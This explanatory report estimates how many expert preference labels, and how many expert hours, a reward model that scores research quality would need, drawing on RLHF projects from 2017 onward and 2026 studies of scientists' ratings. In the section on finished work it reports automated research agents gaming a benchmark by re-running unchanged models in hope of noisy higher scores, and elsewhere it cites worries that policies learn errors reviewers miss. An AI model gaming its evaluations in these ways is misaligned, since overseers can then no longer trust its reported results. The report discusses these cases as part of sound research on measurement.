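# How many expert preference labels a research-quality reward model needs

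## Preference labels, reward models and research without an automatic check

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on recorded human judgments to score outputs roughly as the judges would. Developers then use its scores to train a second model, the policy, which produces the outputs. Companies use this two-step method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to turn raw language models into chatbots. A policy could learn research the same way, with experts comparing the ideas, proposals or whole studies it writes. A preference label is one expert's recorded judgment that one output is better than another, or a rating from which such a comparison follows.

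The prospect matters most for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of that work ends in an argument or an interpretation that no program can check, which leaves expert opinion as the obvious training signal. But few people are qualified to give it, and *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists this among the ways automation could fail, noting that the field is young and has few examples of good work. So it matters how many labels a reward model needs and how many hours of expert time they take.

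### How a comparison becomes a reward

RLHF in its present form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players without access to the tasks' own scores. While the policy acted, people watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better clip of each pair, and a separate network used all the choices so far to learn a reward function, which the policy trained on. Having a person reward every action was impractical because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With the learned reward, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions, at three to five seconds per comparison. An expert comparing two research proposals takes longer because they have to read both first.

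Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because in some domains people found them easier to give than absolute scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred. But a comparison label gives only relative information. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the chosen output may be wrong and only better than the rejected one.

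The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns such choices into scores. If output A has the score r(A) and output B the score r(B), the chance that the expert prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^r(A) turns one expression into the other and leaves only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every output's score does not change the probability. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

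Developers find the scores by maximum likelihood, which means they choose the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert derives the quantity that training minimises, which for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the expert's choice.

Take three proposals and eleven labels, all invented for illustration.

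| Pair | What the experts chose | Fitted score difference | Predicted chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | A in 2 of 3 | 0.69 | 67% for A |
| B against C | B in 2 of 3 | 0.69 | 67% for B |
| A against C | A in 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 80% for A |

With C's score arbitrarily set to zero, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.39. Before fitting, all scores are equal, so every label has a probability of one half and the average loss per label is 0.693. At the fitted scores it is 0.575. The five labels on A against C were hardly necessary here, because odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C multiply to 4 to 1 for A over C, which matches the direct comparisons. The formula saves labels because experts need not compare every output with every other. But the saving depends on quality lying on a single scale, and Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists ways in which real preferences violate this assumption.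 They drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, can be circular when the matter is complex, and reduce several qualities to one number.

Scores for proposals A, B and C can't be used to score a fourth proposal, D. A reward model is therefore a neural network, commonly a language model with one extra layer that turns a text into a single number. Training on the labels adjusts the network's weights instead of three separate scores. What the network learns from A, B and C applies to D to the extent that D resembles them. Most of the labels in a real project go toward this generalization, so a project will probably need more labels if the policy's outputs are more varied.

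The policy then writes several outputs for one request, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes outputs that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the policy wrote A, B and C, the average would be 0.69, so A would become more likely, C would become less likely, and B would not change. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator of research ideas this way, with eight ideas per request. The reward model stays frozen throughout, so no researcher has to judge anything further.

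Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, so training maximises the average score minus β times a measure of that drift, where the developers choose β. Suppose the policy begins by writing A, B and C equally often. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes A 57% of the time, B 29% and C 14%. With β at 0.5, the shares become 76%, 19% and 5%. A lower β makes the policy follow the scores more closely, so errors in the scores do more harm. This is one reason why a single batch of labels rarely suffices.

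The usual measure of the reward model itself is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it picks the output the expert picked. Random guessing gets 50%. In the toy example, the order A, B, C agrees with eight of the eleven labels, or 73%, and no other order does better, since the experts contradicted one another on the remaining three. Published accuracies also depend on how ties are treated. Gu and colleagues leave out pairs that the researcher rated equal but count a tie in the model's predictions as an error, whereas *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), a study of research proposals, drops pairs that either the researcher or the model rated equal. The same model would score slightly lower under Gu and colleagues' rule. Accuracy, which Lambert calls a proxy for a proxy, is also only an indirect measure of what developers want, a policy that does good research.

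### Research that a measurement can score

Some research needs none of this, because an experiment returns a number. The clearest case in alignment is a study from August 2026 by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small language models, among them deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Three to five benchmarks defined success on each failure. For every benchmark an evaluator computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

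share closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to beat the baseline on any one of them. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and a shared leaderboard, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score and started again. The evaluator disqualified methods that significantly damaged general capability.

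For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and they contributed thirty ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%.

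The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. This hardly matters for counting labels, because the agents could see from the benchmark score which method was better. Nobody had to compare two methods by eye, so the experts provided no preference labels.

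People still had to decide which failures to study and which benchmarks to trust. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic post of April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call problems "outcome-gradable" when a held-out metric measures success. Their agents reached 0.97 on such a metric, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. Designing an evaluation also requires judgment. Chen and colleagues place a similar limit on their results, which they warn may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Their study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title now limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

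Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Conceptual research has neither an experiment nor a proof to settle the question, so evaluators have to think the argument through. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may differ. Important fuzzy tasks in alignment include judging whether a result on an honesty test is evidence about a far more capable model and choosing which research directions are worth the effort. Researchers also have to combine evidence across papers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten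 rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings, and scoring each paper separately would not reveal this.

Expert labels would have to supply the reward for research tasks that have no automatic check. Bowkis and colleagues distrust human approval on these tasks, because human judgment errs systematically on the hardest of them and a policy trained on it will learn to make the mistakes reviewers miss. More labels would not fix this if the experts share the same blind spot, since the model would only learn that blind spot more precisely. Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical alignment work, which he thinks people can evaluate about as well as other science, but less hopeful about conceptual work. A label count is therefore at most an estimate of how many judgments it takes to reproduce what experts would say. Whether their judgments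 are good enough is a separate dispute, and a serious one for conceptual research.

### What the labels are supposed to capture

Even with that restriction, "research quality" can mean several things, and each needs different labels.

Ranking ideas takes the least expert time, because the expert reads only a short text and judges the idea's promise before anyone knows whether it works. Gu and colleagues gave researchers a research request and its literature, and asked them to rate each candidate idea from −2 to 2. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), each scientist rated five AI-generated hypotheses, and the ratings were converted into pairs to train a Bradley-Terry reward model.

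Ranking proposals takes more work. Each proposal specifies a method and an evaluation plan, so there is more to read and more that could be wrong. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, reviewers scored proposals for the same research question on each criterion and also ranked them.

Judging finished work means checking whether the code does what the paper claims and whether the data support the conclusion. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were re-runs of an unchanged model in the hope that noise would produce a higher score. A reward model that saw only the idea or the write-up would have had little chance of noticing, so judging finished work well probably requires the code and run records as input, along with labels from experts who have examined them. Finished work is the target closest to what a developer would want, and its labels are by far the most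 expensive.

The number of labels needed from each expert may also depend on whose judgment the model should copy. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of two PhD researchers, who had each rated 2,000 ideas. On PhD 1's ratings, PhD 1's model reached a pairwise accuracy of 76.6% and PhD 2's model 74.7%. On PhD 2's ratings, PhD 2's model reached 80.0% and PhD 1's model 74.6%. The models had evidently learned mostly preferences that the two researchers share, since each researcher's own model was only about two to five points more accurate than the other's. Two people are too few to show how far this holds across a field. If it does hold, experts could divide the labelling among themselves with little loss of accuracy, but a model of one person's taste would need every label from that person.

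When experts split 60 to 40 over a pair, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a small difference in score, which reflects the make-up of the panel rather than one expert's confidence. Lambert also cites Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness, so there may be no single ranking for a reward model to learn.

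Citation counts can provide preference labels that reflect a field's judgment without taking any expert time. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) contains 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and date, with the more-cited paper in each pair labeled as preferred. But only published papers have citations, citations take time to accumulate, and they reflect what a field took up, whether or not it was right. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted. A model trained on those physicists' citations would presumably have rewarded more work on the aether.

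### From labels to hours

With the target fixed, the cost comes down to one line:

expert hours = (labels for a first model × rounds × hours per label) ÷ savings + test labels × hours per label

"Labels for a first model" is the number of labels needed to make a reward model accurate enough to start training the policy. "Rounds" is the number of times experts must label again as the policy's outputs change, with the simplifying assumption that every round is the same size. "Savings" is the factor by which active learning and label amortization reduce expert hours, so a factor of 2 halves them. Active learning selects the comparisons likely to teach the model most, and label amortization uses each expert judgment for many training rewards.

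Label counts depend on whether the unit is a rating or a comparison. Gu and colleagues collected 2,000 ratings per researcher, five for each request. Five ratings yield up to ten comparisons, so the same data could be reported as up to 4,000 labels. Counting ratings is more accurate, because the researchers' time goes into the ratings and one careless rating spoils four comparisons.

To illustrate the formula with made-up numbers, suppose a first model takes 1,000 labels, with three rounds, one hour per label, savings of 5 and 300 test labels. The total is 900 hours, 600 for training labels and 300 for test labels. If the savings rise to 20, the training labels take only 150 hours, but the test labels still take 300, which is two thirds of the new total.

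Neither technique can safely shrink the test set. Comparisons picked for difficulty would misstate the model's accuracy on ordinary ones, and labels from another AI system would measure agreement with that system. The test requests must also be new to the model, which is why Gu and colleagues split their data by request, with 320 for training and 80 for validation. If the true accuracy is 75%, a test of 300 independent comparisons has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and halving that error takes 1,200 comparisons. A two-point gap, like the one between the models on PhD 1's ratings, would be hard to detect with 300 comparisons.

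## How many human labels earlier projects used

Since 2017, developers have published label counts for their reward models ranging from 700 to almost three million. These models scored robot movements, summaries and chatbot answers, almost none scored research, and most of the labelers were contractors. But apart from a few recent projects with scientists, these counts are the only measured evidence for the first term of the formula, the number of labels needed for a first model.

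### Counts from 2017 to 2024

Christiano and colleagues' label counts are at the bottom of the range. Their contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then made 700 comparisons for a simulated robotics task or 5,500 for an Atari game. Teaching a robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a scoring rule, took about an hour of feedback, or something like 700 to 1,200 comparisons at the contractors' usual pace. The robots' reward models probably needed so few labels because the hidden reward in each task was a simple function of distances, positions and velocities, and a person could see the relevant motion in a short clip.

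The number of labels also depends on how much each comparison covers. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips instead, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. A project that judges finished studies is more like the earlier work, so it will have few labels and each will take a long time.

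OpenAI then applied the method to text. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used about 60,000 comparisons to train a model to summarize articles. It learned mostly to copy sentences from the source, which the labelers liked but the researchers did not. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used 64,832 comparisons and produced summaries that people preferred to those Reddit users had written for their own posts.

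Stiennon and colleagues had changed how they worked with labelers. They hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, gave them paid training, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post, and then chose between the summaries. On a subset that both groups labeled, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the training data, two labelers agreed 72% of the time. The improvement can't all be credited to closer supervision, because the second project also used much larger models and a different training procedure.

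The total of 64,832 labels is from the end of the project. Adding up the batches in the paper's appendix gives 10,790 labels for the first reward model, 41,914 for the second, 47,145 for the third and about 64,700 for the last. The first model was good enough for the researchers to train a policy on it, so 10,790 is the better guide to how many labels a first model needs.

Evaluation also took many labels. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a reanalysis of the whole public release, counts 92,842 comparisons in the training files, which include a later batch, and 84,625 in the files that Stiennon and colleagues used mainly for evaluation. A plan based only on the training count would miss almost half of the labeling.

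Chatbots needed more labels, since users ask them about anything. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, a comparison of preference datasets, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) cite 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators. They put the preference training set for Meta's Llama 2 at 2.9 million examples, of which over a million are comparisons that Meta commissioned and the rest come from public datasets. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, had a much narrower task and used 16,000 pairs.

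In the best-documented chatbot project, the Chinese *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 221,866 comparisons that annotators made under written guidelines on helpfulness and safety. The 32-billion-parameter model predicted 65% of the held-out choices, and the 6-billion-parameter model predicted 59%. These accuracies are low, but they were enough to improve the chatbot. Annotators preferred the version trained with a reward model in 30% of comparisons and the version without that training in 15%, and called the rest ties.

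| Project | What people judged | Labels | Agreement or accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated robots, 2017 | Clips of one to two seconds | 700 per task | Policies learned most tasks |
| Atari games, 2017 | Clips of one to two seconds | 5,500 per game | Policies learned most tasks |
| Article summaries, 2019 | Short summaries | About 60,000 | Low agreement between labelers and researchers |
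| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Summaries of up to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) | 64,832 | Labelers agreed 72% of the time, and the reward model came close to one person's accuracy |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Answers to users' requests | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Annotators agreed 73% of the time |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Chatbot answers | 2.9 million, with public data | Reward models 61% to 64% accurate |
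| ChatGLM, 2024 | Chatbot answers in Chinese | 221,866 | Reward models 59% to 65% accurate |

The accuracies come from different tests, so a gap of a few points between two rows means little. The projects also count different things as a label. PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, contains about 800,000 labels, but each marks a single step in a maths solution as good or bad. An expert checking a research argument line by line could produce dozens of such labels from one document.

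### Counts since 2025

Recent counts are harder to find. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. The largest recent public sets he names are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. HelpSteer3-Preference, from 2025, has over 40,000 comparisons, fewer than the Reddit set of 2020. Google DeepMind used 200,000 labels as its conventional baseline when it tested more selective labeling. Reward models trained on scientists' ratings used some of the smallest sets. For example, Gu and colleagues trained each of their models of individual researchers on 2,000 ratings.

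Published counts also leave out labels that developers paid for and discarded. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with smaller contracts costing about $500,000, and expects teams to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Hou, Niu and colleagues removed ties and circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) before training. Developers can pay contractors to replace discarded labels, but a few hundred qualified experts can produce only a limited number, and the discarded labels use up part of that supply.

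### What another doubling of labels bought

The most useful curve for planning is still the one from 2020. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the labels raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. For the labels, that gives

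accuracy with N labels ≈ accuracy with M labels + 1.1 × log₂(N ÷ M)

Going from 8,000 labels to 64,000 is three doublings and raises accuracy by about 3.3 points. Another 3.3 points would take a total of 512,000 labels, if the curve continued that far. The early labels raised accuracy far more. If the 6.7-billion-parameter model ended at around 70%, a little below the rate at which two labelers agreed, then pretraining and the first 8,000 labels together took it from 50% to about 67%, and the next 56,000 labels added the remaining 3.3 points.

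By the same figures, doubling the model's size helped about as much as tripling the labels. ChatGLM's reward models roughly fit this, gaining six points between 6 and 32 billion parameters, or about 2.5 points per doubling. But Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that a reward model with 9 billion parameters trained a better policy than one with 32 billion on AlignBench, a test of general chat in Chinese. They suspect that the larger model had fitted the noise in people's preferences.

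The gain from more data varies by dataset. Shen and colleagues measured learning curves on four public sets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples, with models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The gain was largest on SafeRLHF, a set about the safety of chatbot answers, where doubling the number of examples brought an improvement of 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. On all four sets, larger models gained less from each doubling. Llama 2's reward models, however, were reportedly still improving at 2.9 million examples.

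In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues also trained a policy on more than 200,000 prompts. It improved quickly at first and then hardly at all, although its reward kept rising. This isn't evidence against collecting more labels, because the reward model scored the policy's answers without human labeling. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly reports that overall performance fell when the share of newly collected training prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%.

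For the reward model's own training data, Hou, Du and colleagues found the opposite. Starting with 11,000 maths questions, they varied how many they used and how many solutions each had. Performance, measured by having the reward model pick the best of several new solutions, rose almost linearly with the number of questions. For a training set of a given size, more questions beat more solutions per question. So 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each should train a better reward model than 1,375 questions with 40 each, though both make 55,000 examples.

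This experiment used answers that are either right or wrong, so it is only weak evidence about expert taste. If the result carries over, an expert's hour is better spent on a new research question than on a sixth idea for an old one. But a new question requires the expert to read new literature, while a sixth idea requires reading only the idea. Gu and colleagues compromise with five ideas per request, and nobody seems to have measured what number works best.

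### Why two sets of the same size teach different amounts

Shen and colleagues compared their four datasets on effective sample size, tolerance of wrong labels and the information in each pair.

Effective sample size measures how much of a dataset a model needs to approach its final accuracy. Models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 collection of judgments on how helpful and harmless chatbot answers are, reached 95% of their final accuracy with 10% to 25% of the data, depending on the model. Models trained on SafeRLHF needed at least half. Much of HH-RLHF was therefore redundant for this purpose, so its full size is a poor guide to how many labels the task required.

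Relevance to the task mattered more than the size of the dataset. On RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, a larger training set often brought no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model, gave the best results on chat questions at every sample size, while HH-RLHF did best on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. Shen and colleagues report that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. These results are a reason to spend a small budget on labels for the kind of work the policy will produce, and to doubt that large chat datasets can replace expert labels.

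Shen and colleagues tested tolerance of wrong labels by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs. With 30% of the labels swapped, models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the datasets are extremely robust to noise. But guessing already scores 50%. If the best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave about 55%, barely above guessing, and keeping 95% would leave about 67%. The 79% figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, so in at least one case the noise removed most of the model's gain over guessing.

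Label noise also shrinks the differences between reward scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose experts prefer A to C 80% of the time, a score difference of 1.39 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If 30% of the labels are then swapped at random, A wins only 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted difference drops to 0.49. The model still ranks A above C, so its accuracy is unchanged, but the policy is trained on about a third of the original reward gap. Shen and colleagues observed this effect when they added noise and the predicted probabilities clustered around 50%. A developer could rescale the scores, but that would magnify the errors along with the signal.

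Stiennon and colleagues' experience with real labelers is consistent with the more favorable of these results. Dropping low-confidence labels made their reward model worse, and excluding the workers with the poorest agreement didn't help.

The last measure, information, depends on how different the two answers in a pair are. Shen and colleagues called a pair informative if its answers scored below 0.8 on a standard measure of textual similarity, and compared training on such pairs with training on a random sample of the same size. The informative pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion or more parameters. Textual similarity may be too crude a measure, because two proposals can share most of their text and differ in the one control that makes the experiment valid.

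### What carries over to research

Of these projects' findings, the effect of task breadth probably applies best to judging research quality. Around two thirds of the posts in the Reddit set were about relationships, and a reward model for this narrow task came close to one person's accuracy with 65,000 labels. ChatGLM's reward models had more than three times as many labels and reached at most 65% accuracy, on questions ranging from creative writing to logic. A reward model for proposals in one subfield of alignment is more like the Reddit case, while one for all alignment research is more like the chatbot. Narrowly trained models can still generalize better than expected. The Reddit reward model, trained without labels on news articles, predicted labelers' choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% agreement among the labelers.

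Pairwise comparisons suit long outputs less well. A labeler on the Reddit project read a post and two summaries of at most 48 tokens, and a ChatGLM annotator read about 950 tokens per comparison, including the earlier conversation. A proposal with its related work is many times longer, but a choice between two proposals still yields at most one bit of information. The longer the output, the harder it is to tell from a single choice why the expert made it.

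Even on short texts the reward models learned to favor length. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary. When the edits also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. ChatGLM's policy won 40% of its comparisons on creative writing and lost 8%, but on maths it won 16% and lost 14%. Hou, Niu and colleagues also reported that ChatGLM's reward model struggled to find errors in code, and they think people's preferences lean toward style and formatting. Errors matter most in research, so the label counts from projects like these probably underestimate how many a research-quality reward model needs.

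Stiennon and colleagues defined quality as whatever the researchers judged to be good, then trained outsiders who came to agree with them 77% of the time. This is how a small team got 65,000 labels. In alignment research, the experts' own judgment is the standard, and there may be no larger group they could train to match it that well. Since labels from weaker workers did no harm on Reddit summaries, it would be worth testing whether junior researchers' labels also help before assuming that only senior researchers' labels are good enough.

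Stronger base models should reduce the number of labels needed. Shen and colleagues' larger models gained less from extra labels, and Gu and colleagues reached accuracies in the high seventies with 2,000 ratings, using a model far more capable than any available in 2020. But policies are also getting stronger, and a stronger policy may need a more accurate reward model to learn anything from it, which could offset some of the reduction. When Hou, Du and colleagues kept a 32-billion-parameter reward model fixed and increased the policy from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters, the average gain from training fell from 4.4% to 1.9%.

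### The range this record supports

From these projects alone, a planner would estimate that a first reward model needs between 10,000 and 200,000 labels. The low end is the number used for Stiennon and colleagues' first model, trained for one narrow task, and the high end is about the size of ChatGLM's dataset, which covered many tasks. Both are measured counts, but applying them to research is an extrapolation. The projects in the full table range from 700 to 2.9 million labels, a factor of about 4,000.

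Breadth, noise and the choice of unit explain part of this spread, and the shape of the learning curve explains the rest. At 1.1 points per doubling, gaining five points of accuracy takes about four and a half doublings, or 23 times as many labels. Two planners who disagree only about whether 65% or 70% accuracy is good enough will therefore produce estimates that differ by about that factor. On the Reddit curve, accepting five points less accuracy would cut the labels needed from 64,832 to about 2,800. That is close to what Gu and colleagues collected from each researcher, but well below 8,000, the smallest number of labels at which Stiennon and colleagues measured accuracy.

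## What reward models trained on scientists' ratings achieved

In 2026, five groups asked working researchers to judge research ideas or proposals and published how well a model could predict their answers. Three of the groups fitted a model to the judgments, and the other two used them only to test existing AI judges. Together, these projects are the first direct check on the range of 10,000 to 200,000 labels given in the summaries and by chatbots.

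### Five hypotheses each from thousands of scientists

The largest set of ratings comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had a language model summarize each one's background and central puzzle without the authors' hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed their own hypotheses, and each paper's author received five of these hypotheses.

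Scientists rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility (whether someone could design an experiment to test it) and the probability that it is true. They also rated how willing they would be to adopt it. A comprehension test on the scales and checks for careless answers removed 22.1% of responses. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 5,259 (about one in 21) supplied usable data, giving 25,139 rating sets, each made up of one scientist's ratings of one hypothesis.

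Bao and colleagues turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons for training. Five hypotheses make ten pairs, but if a scientist ranked them h1 to h5, the four consecutive pairs (h1 against h2, h2 against h3, and so on) imply the other six. When they trained on all ten, the model got about 90% of its training pairs right but less than 60% of new ones, so they kept only the four. The other six probably made it easier for the model to memorize how each text fared, because they raised the total number of text appearances per scientist from 8 to 20.

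The supplement's account of the training gives no total for the pairs, but a ceiling follows from the other counts. A scientist who rated k hypotheses supplies k − 1 consecutive pairs, so

maximum pairs = 25,139 − 5,259 = 19,880

Setting aside the 5,000 test pairs leaves at most 14,880 for training. The actual number is lower because Bao and colleagues dropped ties, but each remaining pair can have up to three labels, one per scale.

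They also changed the Bradley-Terry loss so that it used the size of each preference. For one pair the loss is

−log σ(Δ − λm)

where σ is the logistic function, Δ is the model's score for the preferred hypothesis minus its score for the other, m is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and λ is a weight chosen by trial. With λ at zero this is the ordinary loss. With λ at 0.1, a pair rated 8 and 4 has to differ by 0.4 in the model's scores before the formula gives even odds, while a pair rated 5 and 4 has to differ by only 0.1. A wide gap in the ratings therefore pushes the scores further apart. The best λ was 1 for biology and social science, 0.1 for chemistry and 0 for medicine, so the size of the preference didn't help everywhere.

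Bao and colleagues trained one model on all the data and four more on one field each, all starting from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of each single-field model, with the pooled model's accuracy on that field in brackets.

| Field | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 69% (63%) | 62% (57%) | 67% (64%) |
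| Social science | 64% (63%) | 62% (62%) | 67% (64%) |
| Medicine | 67% (62%) | 60% (66%) | 66% (68%) |
| Chemistry | 60% (63%) | 48% (59%) | 62% (68%) |

The model trained only on biology, which supplied 68% of the preprints, beat the pooled model, trained on all fields, on every scale. The chemistry model, with only 3% of the preprints, lost to the pooled model on every scale and fell below chance on feasibility. Labels from the other sciences evidently made up for some of the missing chemistry labels. Bao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of data per field, but that doesn't fully explain it. Medicine supplied 20% of the preprints and social science only 9%, yet the social-science model did about as well as the pooled model on every scale and the medicine model did not. Alignment research is a small field, so the chemistry result is more relevant to it than the biology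 result, and it suggests training on a neighboring field's labels as well.

In a comparison of starting models, the larger model did no better. Qwen3-32B levelled off at 60.4% accuracy and Qwen3-14B at about 61%. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, had gained 1.8 points with every doubling of model size.

Models without this training did worse. Three of the top-ranked reward models on RewardBench scored between 47% and 55%, which means that training on people's preferences about chatbot answers was almost no help in predicting scientists' preferences. Three AI judges scored between 30% and 55% when asked to rate each hypothesis separately. They often gave both hypotheses the same middling rating, which counted as an error. When asked directly which hypothesis was better, the same judges reached 53% to 61%. The best of them, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, reached 59% to 61% on all three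 scales, not far below the trained models. But the judges' answers changed when Bao and colleagues swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question. All three judges date from 2025, so a stronger one might close more of the gap.

### How good is 69%?

Bao and colleagues compared these accuracies with how often peer reviewers agree with each other. They gathered reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences from OpenReview, a website that hosts conference reviewing. For pairs of papers at the same conference, one reviewer's scores put the papers in the same order as another reviewer's scores 61.0% of the time. A model learns less from each label when experts agree this rarely, so it needs more labels.

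61% is a rather lenient standard for the reward model. The comparison identifies reviewers only by their position in the list, so "reviewer 1" of one paper and "reviewer 1" of the other are different people. If the first is strict and the second generous, their scores can reverse the order that either would have chosen after reading both papers. Bao and colleagues therefore call 61% a floor that any reliable model should clear. The fields also differ, since most of the conferences are in computing and the survey covered other sciences. On the other hand, the model's test was harder in one respect, because its test pairs, like its training pairs, were neighbors in a scientist's ranking and never included the easy comparison of a favorite with a last choice.

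The reward model's prompt also included the scientist's own hypotheses. Scientists tended to rate ideas that resembled their own as more probable and less novel, so the model could have gained accuracy just by measuring resemblance. The effect was modest. An increase of 0.1 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1 was associated with ratings about a third of a point higher for probability and a third of a point lower for novelty. Adding the scientist's hypotheses to the AI judges' prompts helped them only slightly. Still, someone training a policy on new alignment questions would have no expert's answer to put in the prompt, and the reward model's accuracy might be lower without one.

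The three scales also don't measure a single kind of quality. A model trained only on novelty got between 41% and 49% of feasibility pairs right across the four fields, worse than guessing, so scientists tended to think the hypotheses that seemed most novel were hard to test. A developer who wanted a single reward would have to weight the scales, and the ratings of willingness to adopt suggest one set of weights. One more point on probability went with 0.31 more points of willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A policy trained with those weights would probably learn to write safe ideas. The three scales, together with field, seniority and the other factors in the analysis, explained only about 40% of the variation in willingness to adopt. That rating is the closest to an overall preference, and the reward model did not learn it.

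### Two researchers and 2,000 ideas each

Gu and colleagues collected 2,000 ratings from each of two PhD researchers and trained a separate reward model on 1,600 of each researcher's ratings. The two models predicted their respective researchers' choices with 77% and 80% accuracy.

They avoided the problem of implied pairs by training on all five ideas for a request at once. They converted the researcher's ratings into shares that add up to 100%, with higher ratings getting larger shares. For example, ratings of 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1 become 59%, 22%, 8%, 8% and 3% at the simplest setting. They converted the model's scores the same way and trained the model to bring its shares closer to the researcher's. Ideas with equal ratings get equal shares, so the model also learns from ties. A second part of the loss penalizes the model when its scores differ from the ratings themselves.

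Several differences may explain why 1,600 ratings from one person gave a more accurate model than thousands of pairs from thousands of scientists. One person's standards are probably more consistent, and Gu and colleagues tested each model on ratings from the person who had trained it. Their pairs were also easier, because some compared the best idea with the worst. They started from a newer, larger model, with 27 billion parameters.

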